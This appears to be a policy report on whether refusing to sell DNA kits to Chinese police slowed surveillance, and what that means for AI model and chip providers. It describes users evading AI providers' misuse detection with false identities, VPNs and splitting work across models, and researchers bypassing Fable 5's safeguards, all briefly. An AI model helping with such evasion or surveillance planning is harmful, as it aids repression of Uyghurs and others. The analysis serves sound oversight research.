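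Quality may still matter for some purposes. In September 2025 Shanghai's criminal investigation police invited bids of up to 8 million yuan for DNA supplies and allowed imported products after a formal justification. Seven months later they set aside 10 million yuan for another order and barred imports. That tender, the Shanghai Public Security Bureau's *采购 Y 和线粒体 DNA 试剂及耗材* (2026), covers 25,000 Y-STR tests, 25,000 ordinary tests and supplies for DNA sequencing. In 2019 Ping An had described Chinese sequencers for forensic work as still in development, but by 2026 Shanghai's police evidently expected to get what they needed without importing it. A ban on imports does not necessarily exclude foreign companies, however, since Thermo Fisher makes kits in Guangzhou.

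Compatibility with the national database is a limited obstacle to changing suppliers. Makers design their kits around the markers that the ministry requires, so profiles from a new kit can still be compared with older ones. For some kits, the Fengxian police in Shanghai asked bidders for a screenshot showing that the product was already on the national database's menu. A new maker has to get its kit onto that menu, but police forces already buy Chinese kits for database work.

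The analyser ties a laboratory to its supplier more closely. The Fengxian laboratory has a Thermo Fisher 3500xL, and the police required the main products they were ordering to match their existing equipment. They explicitly allowed imported gel and reaction plates for the machine.

Buyers may also be becoming less dependent on Thermo Fisher for capillaries. In a July 2026 bid in Gushi, Henan, the declaration lists Ningbo Health Gene as the maker of both the kits and an eight-channel capillary. Thermo Fisher's standard 3500 has eight capillaries, so the part may well fit it. If it does, a supplier that stopped selling capillaries would have less leverage than it might expect.

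### Most of the sampling came first

Thermo Fisher's withdrawals came late in the collection programmes.

| Programme | When the authorities collected DNA | When Thermo Fisher withdrew |
|---|---|---|
| Xinjiang | Guidelines for near-universal sampling in July 2017; 18.8 million people at that year's health checks | February 2019 |
| Tibet | From June 2016; roughly 0.9 to 1.2 million samples by July 2022 | Mid-2023, by its own account |
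| Men and boys elsewhere | Henan from 2014 to 2016; nationwide from November 2017 | No withdrawal |

The Strategist dates the start of collection in Tibet to 2013, which would mean the withdrawal there came even longer after it began. But that date seems to be based on the health checks, and Dirks found no evidence that police used them.

Refusing to sell more kits does not remove anyone from a database, and searching the database takes very few kits. If police find blood on a banned poster, one test is enough to compare it with every profile on file. By the time the company stopped selling, the police had already done much of the work of building the database, which used the most chemicals.

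An earlier refusal might have done more. The best-documented opportunity was the Xinjiang police's September 2016 order for twelve analysers, eight of them made by Thermo Fisher. Chinese firms were already supplying the other four, so the police could probably have found eight more. Suppose that had taken six months, or about 125 working days. If the twelve machines could handle 2,000 samples a day in total, eight could handle about 1,300, and the refusal would have delayed testing of about 160,000 samples.

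The police could still have collected the blood during those six months, because dried blood keeps on a card. In their April 2026 tender, the Shanghai police required bidders to be able to supply extra kits for old collection cards, which suggests that they expect to test some cards long after collection. A shortage of kits or machines would therefore have delayed many of the profiles but not prevented them.

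Xinjiang also did not have to rely on its own machines. The cards fit in an envelope, so a laboratory in another province could have tested them. Ping An estimated that China's DNA laboratories could process more than 10 million samples a year by 2016. Tibet's collection of 150,000 to 200,000 samples a year would have used at most 2 per cent of that capacity. The laboratories also handled criminal cases, so millions of cards arriving at once from Xinjiang would have caused delays, but the Tibetan programme was small enough to absorb.

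Foreign suppliers had the most power before 2006, while Chinese laboratories still had no domestic kits. But the police database was then an ordinary forensic one, so a supplier had little reason to refuse to sell. By the time there was good evidence of mass collection, Chinese companies could already make the kits. If a supplier waits for proof of abuse, refusing may have much less practical effect.

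IBM offers a rough test of whether refusing to supply earlier makes a difference. It told the Associated Press that it had prohibited sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015, and that in 2014 it had cut ties with Landasoft, a Shanghai firm that sold its i2 police analysis software. The mass detentions in Xinjiang began in late 2016. According to Kang, Landasoft's software flagged people for detention, and leaked emails and records show that Landasoft had copied it from i2. Landasoft kept what it had learned as a reseller after IBM cut ties. The comparison is imperfect because software is easier to copy than an analyser, and because the Associated Press also found that Chinese agents had sold i2 to police, including in Xinjiang, through the 2010s.

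A joint refusal by all the foreign makers in 2016 would have had a better chance of slowing the programmes than a refusal by one company, because foreign makers still dominated equipment sales. It could have delayed the programmes by months, or perhaps by a year or two in the regions with the fewest Chinese machines. That is a guess, and it assumes that competitors who had never coordinated a refusal would have agreed on one before most of the evidence was public. Even so, by 2020 the police had more than two dozen suppliers of Y-STR products, many of them Chinese.

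### Costs, attention and other suppliers

A supplier's refusal to sell may raise costs for a police force that insists on American goods and has to buy them from unauthorised dealers. Judging by the prices in Henan, though, a force that switches to a Chinese maker for its kits probably pays less.

Publicity was mostly a cause of the withdrawals. Wang and Moreau attribute the Xinjiang decision to two years of growing attention to the abuses there, campaigning by Uyghur activists and pressure from Congress. There is little sign that the publicity restrained the police, who were still extending the male databases to more provinces in 2022, after five years of critical reports.

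Kuwait's experience suggests that a court can stop such a programme. In 2015 Kuwait passed a law that would have required every resident and visitor to give a DNA sample. The UN Human Rights Committee criticised the law's sweeping scope in 2016, and the country's highest court struck it down in 2017, according to Dirks and Leibold. The government obeyed, as Britain's had after the 2008 ruling, but people in China have no court that could stop their government in this way.

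Pressure on other suppliers has had uneven results. By 2021 Promega was telling journalists that it did no business in Xinjiang, but no other foreign maker seems to have announced that it would stop selling human identification products to police across China. The reseller's declaration in the August 2026 bid to the Fengxian police, for instance, lists a kit from Qiagen, a German-Dutch company, alongside the Thermo Fisher kits.

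Chinese makers have no comparable reason to pull back. Microread Genetics' *2022 年度报告* (2023), an annual report for investors, presents work with police as an achievement. In 2022 Microread and the criminal police in Qingdao completed a trial of a kit that reads fast-changing markers on the Y chromosome. These markers often differ between father and son, so they can help separate men who have the same ordinary Y-STR profile. The company launched a similar kit with the police in Dubai that year. When a foreign supplier leaves, the police may therefore turn to a company willing to develop new products with them.

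A supplier that refuses to sell can reliably end its own participation, whatever its rivals do. Anyone who rejects the excuse that someone else would have sold the kits will count that as a real gain. Thermo Fisher has largely ended its participation in Xinjiang and Tibet, apart from goods that reach the police through resellers, but not elsewhere. The Hebi bid included enough of a Thermo Fisher kit designed for database samples, such as blood cards, for 2,000 tests. Sales for ordinary casework also involve the company, because police can compare DNA from a crime scene with the profiles of people who were never suspects. For example, a kit that police bought this year to investigate a burglary can lead them to suspect a man in Henan because his uncle gave blood in 2015.

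### What refusal costs the supplier

The two regional withdrawals probably cost Thermo Fisher little directly. The company earned more than 10 per cent of its $25 billion revenue in China in 2019, according to Dirks and Leibold. It does not publish its sales of human identification products there.

Ping An's analysts expected China's police to add 8 million profiles a year, which would take about 40,000 kits costing 240 to 320 million yuan, or some $34 million to $45 million. As a rough ceiling, if Thermo Fisher had sold every kit, those sales would have made up less than 2 per cent of its Chinese revenue. Analysers, gel and repairs would add to the total, but Thermo Fisher shared the market with AGCU, Promega and others. So even ending kit sales nationwide would cost the company little revenue.

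Retaliation is a bigger risk, because it could affect the other 98 per cent. China has shown that it will retaliate against a genetics company. In February 2025, during a tariff dispute with Washington, its Ministry of Commerce put the American sequencer maker Illumina on its "unreliable entity list", and in March it barred the company from exporting sequencers to China. It lifted the export ban that November, during a trade truce. The dispute was not about sales to police, but the ban suggests that Beijing believed its laboratories could manage without new Illumina machines, at least for a while.

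On 5 August 2026 the ministry acted against organisations that help the United States enforce its ban on goods made with forced labour in Xinjiang. Global Times' *A GT investigation examines the funding, government ties and questionable business practices* (2026), the state newspaper's account, lists six of them:

- Applied DNA Sciences and Stratum Reservoir, which tested cotton to find out where it had grown;
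- Altana Technologies, which maps supply chains for American customs officers;
- the Responsible Business Alliance, an industry body, and Verité, the labour rights organisation whose workers Chinese authorities had interrogated in 2021;
- Human Rights in China, a New York campaign group.

Chinese organisations and individuals may no longer do business or cooperate with them. The ministry called the measures a response to American sanctions on Chinese companies.

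The penalties affected some organisations much more than others. Applied DNA had already stopped testing textiles, changed its name to BNB Plus and moved mainly into holding cryptocurrency, so it had little left to lose. Altana had won a contract worth nearly $7.5 million from the Department of Homeland Security only a month earlier. The ban matters more to an organisation such as Verité, which needs people in China to do its work. The ban also makes it even harder to arrange the independent audit of Chinese police laboratories that Wang and Moreau want before sales resume.

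None of the six was a supplier that had refused to sell to Chinese police, and there seems to be no record of China penalising Thermo Fisher for either withdrawal. When the company left Tibet, the Global Times attacked the American media. But two regional withdrawals are limited evidence. A company that publicly refused to sell to any police force in China would make a much broader accusation, and Beijing might respond differently.

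## What the DNA cases show for providers of AI models

Thermo Fisher lost track of its kits partway along the resale chain and could not take back an analyser that the police had bought. Many AI models, by contrast, stay with the provider. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on computers that the provider owns or rents, and customers send requests through a chat window or a programming interface (API) without receiving a copy of the model. The provider is therefore better placed to see how the model is used and to withdraw access.

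A company that hosts its own AI model can see each use and refuse the next one. It still sells a general-purpose tool, since a model that can repair a hospital's billing software can also help a police contractor with a database of Uyghurs. Other companies release open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run without the maker's involvement. The maker of an open-weight model may know less about its users than a DNA kit maker does, because a download doesn't require a delivery address.

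### What OpenAI saw

OpenAI has published reports on the misuse of its models since 2024. Several describe users who wanted help with surveillance and seemed either to work for the Chinese authorities or to hope to sell to them. OpenAI banned the accounts in every case below.

OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (February 2025) described a group of accounts that had used ChatGPT to write sales pitches for a tool that searched X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms for calls to join demonstrations about human rights in China. According to the pitches, the tool's findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. One account also used ChatGPT to correct the tool's code.

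That October, OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) reported on a user, probably connected to a government body, who wanted a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The system would compare transport bookings with police records and warn the authorities when people in this category travelled. The proposal did not define who counted as high-risk. Other users asked who funded an X account critical of the Chinese government and who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT gave them only public information, which did not identify the funders or the organisers.

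A case from June 2026 shows how hard it is to decide what to refuse. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes users whose vocabulary suggested a link to the police. They asked ChatGPT for a system to collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", download their videos and send out risk alerts. Kang reports that Chinese police use the term "key persons" for people on their blacklists. ChatGPT wrote about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but did not suggest how to collect it. Any company with a large video archive could use that advice, but these users had explained whose videos they were, so a plain refusal would have been better.

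Requests like these are much better evidence of end use than anything a kit maker had. The user who wanted the Uyghur warning system put its purpose in the title, while suppliers had to infer from the quantities why the Xinjiang police wanted the machines and chemicals listed in their September 2016 tenders.

OpenAI's evidence is limited because the company chooses which cases to publish. It calls the October 2025 set a "limited snapshot" of individual users, not of institutions adopting its models. Nobody outside the company can tell how many similar users it missed. OpenAI could not confirm that any Chinese government body had used the Uyghur warning system or the social media tools. It saw people planning surveillance, whereas Human Rights Watch and Dirks documented police carrying it out.

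### False names and split work

The users in these cases rarely gave their real employers. Some connected through a VPN, which disguises where a connection comes from. In OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a group of accounts drafted emails to American officials and policy analysts in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy. They wrote their prompts in the simplified characters used in mainland China, rather than the traditional characters usual in Hong Kong, and worked mainland office hours. Accounts in OpenAI's *Operation “VAGue Focus”* (2025) posed as employees of three organisations concerned with geopolitics. The practice is not limited to Chinese users. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes operators who hid their Russian origins behind a supposed expert community in Israel.

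OpenAI identified many of these users by their language, working hours and subject matter. A careful supplier might similarly have noticed that 12 analysers were more than Xinjiang needed for crime-scene work. OpenAI's method is more likely to catch careless users. A contractor who wrote in English, worked odd hours and never mentioned the police would be far harder to notice.

Users also divide their work among several models. OpenAI's full October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, notes that the company was increasingly banning people who seemed to do this. In the "Peer Review" case, the code that ChatGPT corrected mostly named Meta's Llama 3.1 as the model that would read the posts. OpenAI saw a programmer fixing bugs, and any surveillance would have happened on a machine it had no connection to.

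A provider may also not know who is using its model when a business customer builds it into a product and passes on requests from that product's users. The provider has a contract with the business but not with those users, just as Thermo Fisher had a contract with a distributor but not with the police laboratory.

### Privacy promises

Monitoring also conflicts with what providers promise their customers. Banks, hospitals and law firms do not want an AI company to keep their documents, and many business customers ask for zero data retention, meaning the provider does not store their requests and replies. A provider that keeps nothing can still block a request as it arrives, but it cannot review a month of requests that each seemed harmless.

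When Anthropic released a powerful model called Fable 5 in June 2026, it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) admits that this carried "real costs for us with customers". By September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the company was offering business customers protections that it called equivalent to zero data retention but that would still let it police misuse. If these protections work as described, they remove much of the conflict between customer privacy and policing misuse, but customers have to rely on the company's claims until someone independent has tested them.

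Monitoring also raises an objection that kit makers never faced. A provider that reads its users' requests to find people building surveillance tools is itself watching its users, some of whom are dissidents, journalists or Uyghurs abroad. The case for monitoring is stronger if automated systems read the requests first, staff look only at what those systems flag, and the provider deletes the rest on a fixed date.

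Automated screening also produces false alarms. Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and replies and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless. Users complained, and in September Anthropic announced changes that would cut interventions by 85 per cent on medical and biology questions and, for some users, by about 60 per cent on cybersecurity. The interventions were part of the reason some developers had been looking for other models, so a provider has a commercial reason to loosen its screening, much as a kit maker's sales staff have a reason not to examine a tender closely.

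Surveillance would be harder to screen for than hacking, because code that matches two lists of people is the same whether the lists belong to an insurer or a secret police force. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider has 100 million users, of whom 1,000 are building police surveillance systems. A classifier that catches 900 of them and wrongly flags one in every thousand other users would flag about 100,900 accounts, of which only one in 112 is a real case. The provider should not ban them all, but 28 reviewers spending half an hour on each account could check them in a year, which a company with 100 million users can afford.

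### The Singapore subsidiaries

In July 2026 OpenAI and Google confirmed to the *Financial Times* that they sold AI services to Singapore-registered subsidiaries of the Chinese technology companies Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, and the Pentagon added BGI to the same list in June. The sales were legal (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*).

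OpenAI had already suspended API access for users affiliated with Alibaba in June, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups*. Combs (2026) reported in *Google highlights 'strong protections' amid AI sales to Chinese subsidiaries* that Google pointed to "strong protections". Il Sole 24 Ore wrote that the news had revived a US debate about extending restrictions like those on advanced chips to AI models.

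These sales differ from the sales of DNA kits in Xinjiang because the sellers could identify the buyer. Thermo Fisher found no record in its system of the dealers who supplied Korla's police, but a company that sells to an Alibaba subsidiary can find out who owns it in minutes. American law let OpenAI and Google decide what to do about such a buyer.

The harm done by the sales is also unclear. No evidence has emerged that Chinese police used these services, and a shopping company in Singapore has many ordinary uses for a chatbot. The worry is that the access could lead to misuse, because the parent companies are subject to Chinese law and the provider sees only what the subsidiary sends.

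Anthropic had restricted sales to such buyers ten months earlier. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars any organisation controlled from a region where the company does not sell, such as China, wherever the organisation operates. That includes any entity more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force such companies to share data or help the intelligence services, whatever their staff would prefer. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) described the ban as the first such public move by a major American AI company, and put the possible effect on revenue in the hundreds of millions.

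The rule would exclude all three Singapore subsidiaries. It resembles the US government's affiliates rule for the Entity List, which the government has suspended until January 2027, so in this respect a private company is enforcing a stricter rule than its government is.

The rule is poorly suited to preventing surveillance, though. It excludes a Chinese-owned toy maker in Vietnam but not a locally owned Singaporean firm that writes software for the police in Urumqi. Repression was also only one of Anthropic's reasons for the rule. The company was worried about distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers, and about competition from Chinese companies. The test Wang and Moreau proposed for kits, which depends on what kind of customer is buying and what an audit finds, fits the DNA cases better.

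### What a reseller can take away

Distillation has a precedent in Landasoft, the Shanghai reseller that copied IBM's i2 software. The program helps investigators analyse and visualise data about suspects. IBM bought i2 in 2011 and licensed Landasoft to sell it to Chinese police.

In April 2015 Nureli Abliz, then an engineer for the Xinjiang government, saw Landasoft's stand at a closed exhibition. According to Kang, the firm was advertising software that it said could help the authorities detain extremists before they caused trouble. A Landasoft project manager wrote in a leaked email that the platform was "developed based on i2". Landasoft's platform powered the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combined Xinjiang's police data and picked out people for questioning and detention. In one week of 2017 the system flagged 24,412 people as suspicious, and the authorities detained most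 of them. IBM says it has no record of anyone selling i2 to Xinjiang's police.

An API customer cannot copy a model the way Landasoft copied i2, because the customer never holds the files. But it can keep whatever the model produces, such as a finished proposal, a working program or a few million answers for distillation, even after the provider closes the account. Providers therefore have to check customers before giving them much help. Waiting until the third year of a contract, as IBM did before breaking with Landasoft in 2014, may be too late.

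Landasoft also shows how weak the checks are when customers can sign up without speaking to a salesperson. In 2018, while Xinjiang's police were detaining people based on its software, the firm opened accounts with Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. Amazon said Landasoft had used its services very little, only briefly, and not for the Xinjiang software. Microsoft said the firm had signed up through a self-service portal that has since been retired. Anyone can likewise sign up for an AI model in a few minutes with an email address and a payment card, and most customers never deal with a person at the company.

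### Nineteen days without Fable 5

A US government order in June 2026 tested how well a provider knows its customers, although the order had nothing to do with surveillance. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of one model: Fable 5 for the public, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States.

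The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and was the first American export control on particular AI models, according to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026). It was a licence requirement under the Export Control Reform Act, which is also the legal basis for the Entity List, according to *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

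Anthropic could not reliably verify its users' nationality at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. On 26 June the government let more than a hundred companies and some government agencies use Mythos 5 again (Zafar, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order.

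Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the order was necessary. Anthropic reported that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and argued that a narrow weakness did not justify recalling a product. The government cited national security but gave few details in public, so outsiders have to rely mainly on the company's account of the risk.

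AI providers cannot easily tell which customers are foreign nationals. A provider may have an email address, a payment card and the location of an internet connection, but none of these establishes nationality. Sorting customers by location would misclassify a French engineer in Boston or an American on holiday in Paris. The problem is worse with business customers. Greenberg Traurig's client note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that companies have built these models into internal tools and automated agents. A foreign employee may use a model through such a tool without the provider knowing that he exists. Under American rules, giving him access to controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States.

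A provider could prepare by collecting identity documents, as banks do. But by Anthropic's count, it had made the model available to hundreds of millions of people. It would have to build an enormous store of passports to establish users' nationality, which matters little for human rights because it reveals almost nothing about what someone is doing. The order would have stopped a Tibetan exile in Delhi from using Fable 5 to translate police notices, but not an American consultant working for a surveillance company. Exiles and dissidents also have more reason than most users to withhold their names.

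In the DNA cases, checking the Urumqi dealers' ownership or nationality would have shown only that they were private Chinese firms. The useful facts were who would end up with the kits and what that organization had done before.

### Closing an account and publishing a model

A supplier that runs its product itself can withdraw it quickly. Anthropic switched off two models worldwide on the day it received the order. When Thermo Fisher withdrew from Xinjiang, the police kept their analysers, and dealers were still supplying the police more than two years later.

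Even a prompt refusal did not always stop an operation. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised the human rights situation in Inner Mongolia and has since become prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The operators had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help, though their posts found almost no audience. The user's other reports described at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen running on the operators' own computers.

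The account was therefore still open two weeks after the refusal. OpenAI may have been monitoring it or may not yet have connected the requests. Either way, it learned of the wider programme only because the user kept coming back. A ban ends the provider's part in the work, but it also stops the provider from learning more, and the user may switch to a model that nobody monitors.

The maker of an open-weight model cannot withdraw it once someone has downloaded the files, and unlike a DNA analyser, the model needs no new chemicals that the maker could stop selling. A licence can forbid surveillance, but the maker cannot see how the model is used on someone else's machine. When OpenAI reported that the "Peer Review" code named Llama, Meta replied that its model was probably one of many tools available to the users, including Chinese ones, according to The Star's *OpenAI bans accounts appearing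 to work on a surveillance tool* (2025). The excuse that users could turn to a rival supplier is truer for AI models than it was for DNA kits in 2016, but it doesn't settle whether Meta bears some responsibility for the use of its own product.

Open-weight models generally lag behind the best closed ones, but the lag matters little for most surveillance work, because every recent open-weight model can sort posts, match names and draft reports. If every closed provider refused a police contractor today, the contractor could download an open-weight model that does the job. The version of Llama in the "Peer Review" code was small enough to run on an ordinary office computer, and the operators evidently thought it good enough to read social media posts. A refusal matters more for tasks near the limit of what models can do.

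Restrictions can also push customers towards models that nobody can monitor. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), U.S. senators complained that the administration's unpredictable orders were increasing the incentive to adopt Chinese open-weight models. They were concerned about American competitiveness, but the argument also applies to human rights. Honest customers who fear another sudden cut-off may move to local models, and providers could then monitor less of what people do with AI.

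### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The buyers discussed so far have been foreign, but in 2026 the most serious dispute over a supplier's limits on surveillance was between an American company and its own government. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions. By early March it had begun banning Anthropic's products across federal agencies, which DigiTimes attributed to the company's refusal to remove safeguards for military use. The Pentagon also designated the company a supply-chain risk.

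In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

The government's case is based on a practical concern. An officer who relies on a model needs to know that a company in San Francisco cannot restrict or withdraw it halfway through an operation, and the events of 12 June showed how quickly a provider can do that. Defenders of the government can also adapt the argument that Casper's supporters made about Tibet, by saying that nobody elected Anthropic and that Congress and the courts already decide what surveillance is lawful.

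Anthropic's side can answer that it asked for a contract that limits the end use, which every serious version of a KYC check requires. EFF's 2011 rule on such contracts did not exempt the US government, and the UN's Guiding Principles do not either. A promise to obey the law is also not the same as a promise not to conduct mass surveillance. American law already lets the government add immigration detainees' DNA to the FBI's database.

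The U.S. government was within its rights to reject Anthropic's contract terms, since a buyer who dislikes a supplier's terms can go elsewhere. But declaring Anthropic a risk gives other providers a reason not to ask for limits at all. Thermo Fisher has suffered no known penalty from Beijing for leaving Xinjiang and Tibet, whereas Anthropic faced a federal ban in its own country.

Anthropic's condition protected only Americans from mass surveillance, but the reasoning behind the Guiding Principles applies equally to Pakistanis and Tibetans.

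The dispute shows a problem with supplier responsibility in AI. A provider can check end use better than a kit maker can because it keeps control of its product, but military buyers have reason to fear that control. Any state with the same fear, including China, will prefer models it runs itself.

### A contractor with police records

The Uyghur warning proposal suggests a way to test all these checks together. Suppose that two Singaporean engineers own a small software firm. A dealer in China hires them to build a system for a city police bureau, and they open an account with an American provider. Over three weeks they make three requests:

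1. Write a program that matches hotel registrations, train bookings and a household register by identity number.
2. Add each person's relatives and show who has travelled together.
3. Send an alert when anyone marked as "Uyghur-related" books a ticket to the city.

| Check | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking connections from China | A contractor who connects openly from there | This firm, and anyone with a VPN |
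| Ownership rule | A subsidiary of a Chinese company | This firm, because Singaporeans own it |
| Nationality check | Everyone with the wrong passport, whatever their work | The purpose of the work |
| Questions about end user and end use | An honest answer, or a lie that public records contradict | A lie that no public record contradicts |
| Screening single requests | Request 3 | Requests 1 and 2, which an airline might make |
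| Reviewing the account's history | The three requests together | Work split between providers, or records the provider has deleted |
| End-use check after delivery | Little, since the program runs on police computers | Nearly everything |
| Closing the account | Any further requests | The program from requests 1 and 2 |

The ownership rule does not block this firm. A nationality check as broad as the June order would stop the engineers only because it stops all foreigners, and an American could still do the same work for the same dealer. Screening catches the engineers only because they carelessly wrote "Uyghur-related". If they had written "category 7", request 3 would look like ordinary commercial data, such as an airline's list of frequent flyers.

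The best chance of catching this kind of use is to combine automated review with know-your-customer (KYC) questions. The review flags an account that is joining travel, family and identity records about a large number of people. The provider pauses that work but does not ban the account, since the customer could be a railway or a health ministry. It then asks whose records these are, who will receive the alerts, and what will happen to the people on the list. A railway can answer in an afternoon and show a contract. Engineers building the system for a police bureau have to name the bureau or invent a customer, and a reviewer can look up whether that customer exists.

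This order of events spares nearly everyone else, because the provider questions only customers whose requests already resemble surveillance. A student who wants help with an essay doesn't need to show a passport. EFF limited its own checks to government end users for much the same reason. A provider can't always tell in advance which customers are backed by a government, but it can see what they are building.

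The engineers may still succeed, because they have the program from the first two requests and a downloaded model could write the alert in a few minutes. If the provider asked its questions after request 1 instead of waiting until request 3, the engineers would have to build most of the system elsewhere.

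## What the DNA cases show for providers of compute

The two engineers in Singapore could finish their warning system with a downloaded model, but they would still need a computer to run it. A compute provider can either sell AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models, or keep the chips in its own data centre and rent out time on them, which is the main business of cloud computing.

Selling a chip resembles selling a DNA analyser to a police laboratory. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, pointed out that an exporter cannot take a chip back or control what the buyer does with it. A chip seller has even less leverage than the maker of an analyser, because a chip runs for years on electricity and cooling, without the gel and kits that an analyser needs. A provider that rents out chips knows how much computing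 each customer uses and can cut a customer off at any moment.

### Licences for chips

The American government controls advanced chips more tightly than DNA kits. Most kits need an export licence only if the buyer is on the Entity List, but since October 2022 exporting advanced chips to China has required one whoever the buyer is. Egan and Heim list human rights abuses and military uses among the reasons for the chip controls.

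In January 2026 the government relaxed its policy for one class of chips and attached customer checks to the licences. Officials had until then presumed that they would refuse applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), they judge each application on its merits if the seller provides, among other things:

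- a description of the Chinese buyer's KYC procedures for keeping prohibited parties from using the chips remotely;
- a list of the intended remote users who are in China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran, or whose parent companies are based there;
- confirmation that a buyer who rents out the chips will not pass models trained on them to undisclosed users without the bureau's permission.

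An American laboratory must also test a sample from every shipment, but it tests the chips' performance and learns nothing about the buyer.

These conditions go much further than anything American law requires of a kit maker, because a chip seller must now learn who its customer's customers are before it ships. Their weakness is that the Chinese buyer does the screening and writes the description of it. The bureau promises to confirm the seller's certifications routinely, but its officers cannot enter a Chinese data centre without Chinese consent.

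The prohibited parties include everyone on the Entity List, so a buyer may not let Xinjiang's police use the chips. They also include "military end users", which the export regulations define to cover national police. A broad reading would exclude every police bureau in China, since all of them come under the Ministry of Public Security, but it is unclear whether a county bureau counts as national police. A private contractor that analyses camera footage for the police would be even harder to exclude.

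### Smugglers and resellers

Buyers who cannot get a licence can use intermediaries, as Xinjiang's police did to get DNA kits. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty after exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. In a related case, prosecutors alleged that smugglers had bought chips through straw purchasers, pretended that the customers were in the United States or in countries such as Thailand, and replaced Nvidia's labels with labels for a made-up company.

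The sum is about 300 times what reporters could trace in sales of Thermo Fisher equipment to Xinjiang's police after the company's withdrawal. In both trades, a dealer with an ordinary-looking name stood between the supplier and the end user. But American agents could arrest the chip smugglers, who worked partly from American warehouses, and could not reach the dealers in Urumqi.

Some of the Texas company's chips were H200s, a model the government opened to licensed sales about five weeks after the announcement. A change in American policy loosened the limit on sales, as it did when the forensic institute came off the Entity List.

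Customers can use controlled chips without an export licence or smuggling by renting access to them. Chinese companies have allegedly used controlled AMD and Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. House passes bill to stop Chinese companies*. The data centres' owners may have bought the chips legally. The Commerce Department does not treat cloud computing as an export, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), so renting generally needs no licence.

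The owner of such a data centre has a role like that of a kit reseller, except that it keeps the chips. A dealer who sells a box of kits to the Korla police learns nothing more about how the kits are used, whereas an operator who rents chips to the police has a continuing record of when and how heavily they use the chips, and can stop the service at any time.

### Know-your-customer checks for rented compute

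Egan and Heim wanted the US government to use this control. Under their scheme, compute providers would verify the identity of customers whose use passed a threshold, keep records, look for signs of fraud, and report customers who matched a high-risk profile set by the government. The Commerce Department would run the scheme and could require providers to deny access to certain customers. The US would also press other countries to adopt similar rules, so that customers could not avoid them by switching to foreign providers.

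The threshold would be a total number of operations (calculations), which providers can work out from the chip-hours they already bill. An H200 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ an hour. The best-known threshold is 10²⁶ operations, from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. A customer would need to run 10,000 H200s at full speed for nearly four months to reach it. Few customers use that much compute, so the threshold would not affect most of them.

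Egan and Heim aimed their know-your-customer proposal for compute providers at the most capable new models, which they feared could help people build biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. They left the large-scale use of finished models for later work.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) concludes that providers can probably use billing records and basic technical data about how their hardware is running to tell how much compute a customer has used and for what type of work, such as training a large model or running a finished one. Training a large model typically keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks, with constant traffic between them, while the load from a model that answers requests rises and falls with demand.

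A provider cannot tell what kind of data a model was trained on, or check other details of the work, without direct access to the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will eventually let customers prove such details without revealing anything else. For now, a police force watching railway stations and a railway counting passengers might each rent eight chips, run an image model on them all day, and use them most heavily during the morning rush hour. Their usage records would look much the same.

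### A billion faces a day

Rules that apply only above a very large compute threshold would not identify such a customer. Suppose a police force runs face recognition on a billion camera images a day, and each image takes 10¹⁰ operations. The total would be 10¹⁹ operations a day, or 3.65 × 10²¹ a year. The figure for operations per image is an assumption, not a measurement of any police system, and real recognition models vary widely in size.

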